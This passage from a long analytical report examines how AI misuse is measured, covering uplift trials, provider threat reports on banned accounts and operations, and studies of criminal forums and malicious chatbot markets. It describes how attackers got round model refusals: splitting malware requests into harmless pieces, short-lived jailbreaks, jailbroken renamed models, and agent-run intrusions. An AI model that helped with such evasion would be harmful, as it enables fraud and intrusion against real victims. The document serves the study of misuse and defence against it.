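Lukošiūtė and Swanda's narrower claim holds up. Nobody could have predicted the number of phishing attacks from the models' ability to write them. Their suggestion that research on AI-written phishing may have little to do with real-world impact is harder to defend, because the average reported loss is now eighteen times what it was in 2023 and nobody has established why.

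Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to an older precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to make a classifier go wrong. By early 2025, more than 18,000 papers had cited the 2013 work that started the field, over 7,700 of them in connection with image classification. Yet the two researchers found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used the mathematical versions of these attacks to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

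This is a fair warning about research priorities, but a weaker guide to what criminals will do with language models. Making adversarial examples took mathematical skill, and an attacker could wear a mask instead. Chatbots, however, are often the easy option, and criminal groups have already adopted them.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) makes real-world use a formal part of the assessment. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Testers establish plausibility by finding out whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. They assess performance by measuring how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with other tools. Observed use is whether anyone actually uses the system to do it.

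Some performance studies get quite close to real conditions. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, to see whether a propagandist could fake public opinion. The legislators' offices answered the model's letters only a few percent less often than the ones people wrote. The experiment measured success against real targets, which a test on a simulated network cannot do. But the researchers sent all the letters themselves, so the experiment did not measure how many propagandists would send such letters.

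Goldstein and Sastry want investigators of observed use to establish what people use the system for, who they are and how often they do it. They imagine testers who worry that terrorists will ask a model to design a chemical weapon. The terrorists might instead use it to work out the timing and communications for a familiar kind of attack, and the requests about chemistry might come from a government short of chemists. A single such request would also be very different from routine requests by dozens of groups, although the laboratory result would be the same in either case.

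Goldstein and Sastry regard observed use as direct evidence of how likely misuse is, because it requires no assumptions about what attackers might want. But they do not rank it above the other stages of assessment. Much misuse goes undetected, and if the undetected cases differ from the known ones, collecting more of the known kind can make the overall picture less accurate. Attackers who ignored one model may also use its successor. Goldstein and Sastry therefore advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage.

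Their historical example shows how experts can overestimate one threat and miss another at the same time. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual abuse material. A test of whether published code helped the Soviets would have examined the wrong people and the wrong use, however well designed it was.

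The same can happen with AI, because testers can only test for uses that somebody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry describe one that testers might overlook, in which a system with a synthetic voice and access to a radio breaks into air traffic control channels and causes a crash. Testers would not check whether the voice could fool pilots unless somebody had thought of this use.

Tests can also understate a known danger, as AISI warned about its own results. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that some models showed more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured once outsiders gave them better supporting software.

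### What only a controlled test can do

Laboratory tests are still necessary because a model that the public cannot yet use has no record of misuse. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, before its release, a count of misuse cases would have been zero and uninformative. Goldstein and Sastry say that one of the main advantages of early testing is that developers can begin to assess the risks before exposing anyone to them.

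Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise the objection that researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening. A skill that looks useless to criminals this year may become useful when the price falls or someone builds a convenient tool around it. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Both points seem right, and the growth of agents since they wrote strengthens the case for early warning.

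Waiting for cases of a rare catastrophe is unacceptable, and it would also be uninformative. If biological attacks involving a model happened at random at an average rate of three per decade, about one decade in twenty would still pass without any (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Ten years without an attack therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a rate just under three per decade. Those ten years would also cover several generations of models, and only the last would matter for the decision at hand.

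In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so uplift trials should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. Their example is a fivefold uplift, meaning that people with the model perform five times as well as people without it. They also argue that researchers shouldn't be reassured by "no significant difference", and should instead check whether the whole interval of plausible effects lies below a limit set in advance. By the fivefold standard, the laboratory biology trial by Hong and colleagues was reassuring, because its interval ended at 2.62, but the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues was not, because its interval ran to 6.87. Whether fivefold is the right limit for help with a virus is as much a political decision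 as a scientific one.

Experiments can also estimate what people would have managed without the model. Records of real attacks almost never show this. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone, to find out whether the person contributed anything beyond passing on its answers.

Researchers cannot ethically have participants carry out the harmful task, so they use a harmless substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing substitutes by how well performance on them predicts performance on similar tasks, and give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a strong result. At an R² of 0.25, the substitute accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance on those similar tasks, which leaves a lot of room for error even before researchers extend the prediction to the dangerous task.

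Because a large human trial takes months, they also propose predicting each new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, based on how uplift varied with those scores in past trials. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a limit. This could work for small updates, but an equation fitted to trials with chatbots might well have failed to predict the jump that RAND found when it switched to an agent.

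The harm a model adds depends on both how much it helps attackers and how many of them use it, so a convincing negative result is more useful than a positive one. If a model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success or save attackers time or money, it adds no harm, however many of them use it. If it helps a lot, the harm could still be anywhere from none to catastrophic. But convincing negative results are hard to get, because testers can seldom be sure that a better prompt or better supporting software would not have changed the result.

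Capability tests are therefore best used to decide what safeguards a model needs before release and what investigators should look for afterwards. Uplift trials can estimate how much a model helps a particular kind of person, if the trial is large enough and the model recent enough. Researchers have to examine records of actual use to learn how many people misuse models and how often. They may also find uses there that no one had thought to test. Most of those records belong to the companies that run the models.

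## What AI developers see on their own platforms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the threat actors they catch using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These reports are the most direct public evidence of what attackers ask leading models to do. They are much weaker evidence of how many attackers there are or how much damage those attackers cause, because each company chooses which cases to publish and rarely sees what its users do elsewhere.

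### From a flagged request to a ban

An investigation usually starts when an automated detector flags an account or someone outside the company sends a tip. A single suspicious request seldom shows whether the user is misusing the model. OpenAI's October 2025 collection of cases, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. For instance, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many conversations.

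Investigators then try to link accounts to one another and to known groups. They compare languages, working hours, servers and the code that users paste in. In one of OpenAI's cases, someone had reportedly also used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. OpenAI tied the Russian-speaking developer to criminal groups because the account holders had posted evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. The clues are sometimes inconclusive. A cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean resembled what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the accounts to them.

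Once satisfied, the company bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its detectors. It also shares indicators with other companies and the authorities, which are traces such as server addresses and domain names that defenders can look for in their own records. A ban does not always end the activity. The same collection includes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban.

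### A year of banned accounts

Most provider reports describe a handful of cases in detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tallies activity across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The three Anthropic researchers chose these from the accounts banned in that period because the company had enough detail on each to work out the user's techniques.

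The researchers took a summary of each account's activity and matched the techniques in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broad stages or goals of an attack. The average was 16.7 observations per account and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so the researchers probably counted each technique once per account. If so, a user who wrote one malicious program counts the same as a user who wrote hundreds.

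| What users of the 832 accounts sought help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading inside a breached network) | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and few wanted help once they were inside a network. The accounts alone don't show whether attackers prefer to do the later work themselves, whether Anthropic often banned them before they got that far, or whether they used a different tool for it.

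Four in five of the users misused the agent program Claude Code rather than a chat interface. The product they used made no detectable difference to how dangerous the researchers judged them to be.

### The risk score

To make that judgement, Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

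Security analysts more often multiply, treating risk as threat times vulnerability times impact. Multiplication suits a forecast of whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one necessary ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and a case can deserve it even if one part scores zero. They give the example of an actor with clear criminal intent who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victims. Suppose, for illustration, that each part runs from 0 to 10 and this actor gets 8 for threat, 7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. The product is 0, so the case would drop off the list, but the sum is 15 out of 30. Their other example is a beginner with no bad intent who accidentally produces a dangerous program while experimenting. The company would still want to know that its model had helped produce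 it.

Because the score is a sum, it is hard to interpret. The researchers say it measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Two accounts can also reach the same score for different reasons, one because a skilled group was behind it and the other because the model did most of the work.

The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique distinguished high scorers as clearly. Technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most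 skilled about 20. This comparison covers only people already using Claude, so it cannot show whether unskilled attackers gain the most from models.

### More dangerous users, or better detection

The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

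That concession matters because if Anthropic's investigators became better at finding serious cases in particular, or at documenting them fully enough to include, the share would have risen even if attackers had changed nothing. The researchers' main reply is that the mix of techniques changed too. Between the two halves, searching for user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and other tools by 12%. These changes fit a move towards work inside breached networks, but they are small next to a 1.7-fold rise, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16 throughout.

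Both could be true if many accounts were close to the line between low and medium risk, because a slight general increase would have moved many of them into medium risk. The models also improved during the year, and the score includes the model's contribution, so it could have risen because Claude did more of the work for the same sort of person.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. They may well be right, but their sample cannot establish this because the accounts were chosen for their detail. A repeat of the study will also be hard to compare with the first, because Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the behaviour that went with high scores, so it should find more of that behaviour.

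### The attacker who looked ordinary on paper

One actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the full 100. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for threat actors that abuse AI. The group was behind the largely automated intrusions disclosed in November 2025 and, by Anthropic's account, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

GTG-1002 used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors had a similar profile, and several low-risk ones used more. The group stood out because it had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and built software around it, so that the model could choose and carry out the steps itself. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques, records each step but not who or what chose it. A person working through the same 30 techniques by hand for months would look identical in ATT&CK. Anthropic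 is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour to the catalogue.

GTG-1002's perfect score is weaker support for the scoring method than it may seem. Anthropic developed the method in a study that included this case, its most notorious, and would probably have rejected a method that ranked it in the middle. The comparison of techniques doesn't have this problem and is more useful, because it shows that estimating danger by counting an attacker's techniques will miss attackers who have automated them.

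### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the study of 832 accounts. It describes at length selected operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The victim of unauthorized distillation is the developer, so it belongs with attacks on the model rather than with the other six areas.

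Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Only one, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos-class models. The company credits these models' safeguards, at least for the absence of hacking cases. The safeguards may have helped, but attackers also had less opportunity to misuse these models, since in June 2026, well into the period covered, Anthropic was still studying its most capable model's hacking skills before making it widely available.

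Anthropic also tries to judge uplift by asking how far AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth. One example is GTG-20006, an actor it describes as engaged in Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operators had AI agents test whether security products could recognise their malware, and rebuild it whenever it was detected. This made the operation faster, because defenders normally gain time when they learn to detect a tool. For scale, investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. For depth, the actor stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

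These are careful observations, but they don't measure uplift as RAND's trial did, because there was no comparison group of Russian spies working without Claude. Midnight Blizzard was capable before language models existed, and Anthropic's investigators had to rely on their own judgement of what it could have done without one.

Anthropic describes GTG-20006 in some detail. It gives an alias used by one operator, names the malware and estimates what was taken, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It doesn't name the victims. The central claim, that Claude did much of the work, rests on the company's description of logs that only its staff have seen.

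Outsiders played a larger part in uncovering a second case. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, that promoted Russia and attacked France. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project had reported that Wagner founded and funded the station, and it independently confirmed who was involved.

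This case is better supported than most. It also suggests that Anthropic had not found the account through its own detectors, even though it was used for propaganda work every day. The company placed the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, which measures in six steps how far an influence campaign spreads beyond where it began. Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine audience.

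### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI and Google publish on different schedules and draw on different evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Claude accounts, checked against public sources | ChatGPT and developer accounts, checked against public sources | Gemini accounts, investigations of breaches, and tracking of hacking groups |
| Schedule | Case reports in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026; the 832-account study in June 2026 | Collections of cases up to February 2026, then shorter reports in June, August and October | Roughly every quarter since November 2025 |
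| Main subjects | Seven areas, from hacking to weapons | Scams, influence operations and hacking | Mostly hacking, with some influence operations and distillation |
| Usual unit | Operations, and once accounts | Networks or operations | Hacking groups and malware |

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks misusing its models. It found no evidence that the models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. Scammers and hackers were adding ChatGPT to their existing methods to save time and avoid errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reached a similar conclusion about propaganda. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter most.

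In one case from the February collection, an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested to the provider that the campaign had later gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal would count as a success in a tally of blocked requests, although it apparently did not prevent the campaign.

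Since then OpenAI has mostly published single operations or pairs of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, covers accounts that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, apparently to small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. The Russian operators ran a research centre under a false identity. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian campaign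 in Category Five, its first at that level. If so, people wrote much of the material in the furthest-reaching campaign OpenAI has disrupted.

Google draws on broader evidence, which includes Gemini accounts, the work of its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates breaches for other organisations, and its own research on hacking groups. Its conclusions have become more alarming overall, though not with every report. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, said that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, was more restrained and reported that no government-backed hackers or propagandists had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

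In May Google announced that its analysts had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that they believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use this one in mass attacks. It bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid password. Google alerted the maker and may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

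Google's analysts did not believe that Gemini was involved, so they had to judge from the code whether a model had been used. The code contained long teaching-style comments, had the tidy layout of a textbook example and gave a severity rating that a model had evidently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote it. Google also said it was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw, but the evidence for that is less direct. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the logic of the targeted software, and language models are better at noticing such errors than conventional scanning tools are. A person could also have noticed it and then asked a model to write the code. If the criminals used another company's hosted model, that company may have the conversation in its logs.

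The September tracker described how agents were being used. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a team of them to build and launch, in less than six hours, a large operation to steal login details. In November, Google announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

The three companies seem to contradict one another most in the autumn of 2025, when, within about six weeks, OpenAI found nothing new, Google announced a new phase of AI abuse and Anthropic disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign. Some of the difference comes from how their products were used. Most of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused an agent, which can carry out an attack, whereas in OpenAI's malware case the developer took code away and used it elsewhere. The companies also meant different things by "new". OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers abilities they could not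 have got from public sources. Anthropic would have given much the same answer to that question even in September 2026, when it wrote that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. It argued that familiar attacks now needed far less skilled labour. On that reading, the companies agree about the methods and disagree mainly about how much the reduced need for skilled labour matters.

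### What the reports leave out

None of these figures is a rate. Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many people used Claude, so we cannot calculate what share of either the 832 accounts represent. The finding that 67% of the accounts were used to write malware applies only to users who were caught and well documented. It cannot be extended to all criminals who use Claude, and still less to criminals in general.

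Readers also cannot add the companies' figures together, because an operation may involve one account or hundreds, and the figures may cover different kinds of misuse. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single distillation campaign, an attempt to copy a model. In a simple count of abusive accounts, that campaign would outnumber Anthropic's whole sample of hackers by about eighteen to one.

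Providers know little about what happens after users leave the platform. In February 2026 OpenAI described a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned that it could not verify their claims. Scam workers who report to a supervisor have reason to exaggerate, as do propagandists, whose progress reports supplied much of the evidence on the Chinese campaign.

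The companies also have interests in what they publish. A frank report on misuse is embarrassing, which is a reason to believe it, but it also makes the company look vigilant and sometimes helps sell a product. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), the post that accompanied the November tracker, promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns, one of which consisted of posts from accounts likely based in China claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The campaign may have been exactly as described, but OpenAI had a stake in the debate because it needs those data centres, and only OpenAI held the account records.

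Favourable statistics call for the same caution. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. Scammers have a reason to hide their purpose that people checking a suspicious message lack, so the estimate may undercount scam use. If OpenAI counted only the scam use it detected, and detected a third of it, a reported ratio of three to one would correspond to a true ratio of one to one.

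### How far outsiders can check

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covered the campaign against Japan's prime minister and quoted a reply from someone who did "not see any basis" for the allegations. Such a denial is hard to refute because the conversations are private. Publishing them could expose innocent people's data, help criminals avoid detection and give others a working method to copy, but keeping them private leaves the public relying on the company's word.

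Agreement between companies can help confirm a finding if they observed the same thing. A Google forecast that attackers would adopt agents does not confirm Anthropic's report a week later, in November 2025, that one espionage group had done so, although the trade publication MSSP Alert presented the case as echoing the forecast. The telecommunications company Verizon included some results from the 832-account study in its annual report on data breaches, but this does not make Verizon a second source, because Anthropic supplied the analysis. OpenAI provided better corroboration after Anthropic exposed an influence operation. It recognised the people behind the operation as ones it had itself banned the year before.

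The indicators that companies publish are their best answer to the criticism that nobody can check their claims. Anthropic lists server addresses and domains for several of the hacking cases it reports. A security team can search its own records for them, and a match on a breached machine is evidence independent of Anthropic's account of the conversations. Journalists can also test a company's claims about an influence operation. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers whom the Burke Institute listed as affiliated say the listing was false.

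Anthropic says the actor in the GTG-20006 case broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach guests' devices. Microsoft's threat researchers had described this part of the operation, a way of stealing data and delivering malware, under the name CaptiveCrunch in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Their account makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic invented or badly misread the attack. It does not confirm how much of the work Claude did, because a guest's infected phone looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the malware.

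OpenAI's Korean-language case shows that these two questions can have different answers. The accounts' activity overlapped with a hacking campaign that the security company Trellix had documented, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware. The hackers may have used ChatGPT for other parts of their work.

Google can occasionally link Gemini requests to attacks itself, because it also sees attacks on the networks it monitors. In its February tracker, Google describes an actor that used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same actor send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. This evidence does not show whether the messages deceived anyone.

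A model's role in an attack is easiest to check when the malware contains the evidence. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and acts on the answer. The instructions to Gemini are written into the program, so any researcher with a copy can read them. ESET, a security company with no access to Gemini's logs, was the first to identify PROMPTSPY.

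## Evidence from criminal forums and AI marketplaces

People on criminal forums compare models from different companies, swap advice on running open-weight ones privately, and complain about those that disappointed them. Many of these forums are open to anyone, so researchers can study them without relying on what AI companies report about their own customers.

Researchers usually start with a scraper, a program that automatically saves a website's pages. They search the saved posts for words such as "GPT" or "Claude", read a sample of the matching discussions and label each by theme. Those who study sellers also record prices, sometimes buy the product, and check months later who is still in business. But people on forums boast, speculate and advertise, and fraudsters have good reason to keep quiet about methods that work.

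### How the forum study worked

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The title names two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", AI agents let one person run an operation that now takes a gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants help individuals but leave the business of cybercrime largely unchanged.

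The researchers searched for AI-related words and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They then dropped every thread that began before the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. The search words included "model" and "prompt", so this total is not a count of discussions about AI.

They chose threads in three ways. They took 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a clustering program had identified. A small open-weight language model had labelled the other 2,603 as related to vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write it. Two researchers coded all 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They do not report how often the two coders agreed, and they acknowledge that the results depend heavily on their interpretation.

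The language model selected about four-fifths of the coded threads. Roughly 80% of its selections were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong subcategory. Hughes and colleagues warn that its selection would have been "wholly misleading" on its own, because it consisted mostly of long discussions about coding. The random and topic samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common.

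### Coding help for people who could already code

Until the end of 2025, forum members used chatbots much as other programmers did. They asked for code they would once have copied from a website, for explanations of error messages, and for reminders of commands. Most of the successes they described came from their legitimate jobs and hobby projects. Members said users had to know enough to spot the model's mistakes and ask for the right correction. Beginners got more from the ready-made attack scripts that members sell or give away than from chatbots.

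Those scripts help explain why better coding tools changed so little. Most of the criminals on these forums had never needed to write much code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a model built into it. They also found no beginners learning to hack from jailbroken chatbots, and many newcomers wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

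After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. Some turned to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the downloaded copy, but these were slower and less useful. The complaints suggest that safeguards delay and frustrate casual offenders, but don't show that safeguards stop a determined attacker.

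Models made more difference to schemes that earn very little per attempt and depend on volume. Members used them to fill websites with text that would attract search traffic and advertising money, to run social media bots, and to write to the targets of romance scams. One said he answered his targets in a cloned voice in real time. In 2023 a seller offered fake nude images of any woman at $1 each, or 90 for $75. Many of the schemes still took a lot of manual work, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to companion chatbots.

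### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for vibe coding on a large scale, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Beginners still complained that they could not produce anything useful with it. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Forum members used agents mainly for dull administrative work and running bots.

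The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier period. Of the 575 threads the researchers read, a language model had selected 548 (95%) because they discussed vibe coding, so the sample can't show how common vibe coding is. The number of threads that mention Claude doesn't depend on this selection, and it also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the wide adoption is probably real.

It is harder to be sure that only skilled people benefited, because a beginner who succeeds has less reason to post than one who is stuck. Hughes and colleagues answer that a working method would bring its owner money and status, so they would expect to see people selling it or writing guides. This is a good argument about open forums, but a weaker one about people who have moved to Telegram or Discord, as the researchers concede some may have.

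### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This appears to flatly contradict the forum study. The dates do not explain the conflict, because the forum data cover more than half of the period from which the company took its cases.

However, the attackers in Anthropic's report differ from the people on the forums. The forum researchers set out to study the everyday criminal underground, not governments or organised crime, so Anthropic's Russian espionage case falls outside their subject. Many of the other attackers in the report were not beginners either. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates at a school of computing. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was being interviewed for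 a job in offensive hacking. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another actor had broken into hotel-booking platforms before turning to AI companies. Several more were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large-scale data theft.

The best evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and took over at least four sites. In another attack, the activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A few years ago, people would have suspected a team. But the attacks do not show how much the activist already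 knew, and someone who could direct several AI agents and check their findings may have known a good deal.

"Sophisticated" also has two meanings here. Anthropic compares each campaign with the number of skilled operators it would have needed a year earlier, while Hughes and colleagues look for beginners who can now do something they could not do before. Both findings could be true if AI lets a competent programmer do the work of a whole team. Anthropic's explanation, that AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling", fits this programmer better than it fits a novice.

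A rare success could also be missing from a sample of forum threads but prominent in Anthropic's reports. If one forum thread in a thousand came from someone running a campaign like the activist's, a random sample of 300 threads would have a 74% chance of containing none (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Anthropic looks for such people and publishes the most notable cases.

There is still disagreement about complete beginners. RAND's retest with an agent suggests that a beginner can now complete at least some attacks with a model's help. It does not show that beginners are making a living this way, and one possible reason they might not be is that finished programs can be hard to sell, as some forum members found. But much of the forum evidence comes from people who had to run and repair the model's code themselves, so it could go out of date as quickly as RAND's original trial did.

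The forum researchers' main advice to policymakers is "don't panic". That seems right for everyday cybercrime, but less so for a political party targeted by a capable attacker.

### From WormGPT to stolen accounts

In 2023, sellers on criminal forums began to advertise chatbots that would supposedly write malware or phishing emails on request. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 AI-related phrases and collected 13,353 listings. Filtering with GPT-4 and checking by hand left only 25 listings that advertised a malicious AI service, and these covered 14 services. The study found another 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

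The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. Several were renamed OpenAI models, some with a jailbreak prompt added. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Other WormGPT customers reported the same.

The study's best-known figure is $28,325, the total of 84 payments that Lin and colleagues traced to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. Such revenue is a sign of demand for AI-written malware, as reports often say. But if many of the buyers got nothing, part of the money came from cheating would-be criminals and paid for no misuse.

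By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the old models they depended on, and the websites of the other two had shut down. WormGPT's makers announced that they were closing and blamed media attention, but forum users kept mentioning the product. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations, and Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions, more than any other. Using mentions to estimate use would therefore rank WormGPT first, even though it had a record of not reaching its buyers.

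Some criminals learned to make their own substitutes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. Starting from 1,218 known examples, they traced which models developers had built from which others and identified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. The most popular, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without safeguards, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime. The 32 related listings they found on three criminal forums are better evidence of misuse. Experienced members were giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to WormGPT, which had cost about €109 a month.

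By 2026 there was also a large trade in access to mainstream models. Thieves steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's paid account, and sell them through brokers. According to Anthropic, the buyer gets computing power at the customer's expense, and the activity appears under the customer's name. That makes misuse harder to count by account. Criminals also cheat each other in this market. One group sold cheap access to what it called Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Hughes and colleagues noticed more fake offers of Claude access on the forums in 2026.

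It is less clear whether criminals are buying finished AI attack tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* reports that analysts at the security company Sophos found such kits increasingly common on underground markets. The analysts covered dark-web marketplaces and messaging apps as well as forums, so they may have seen products that the forum researchers missed. But the kits' reported abilities are the sellers' own claims, and after WormGPT it would be unwise to trust them without testing a copy.

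### Searching OpenAI's own store

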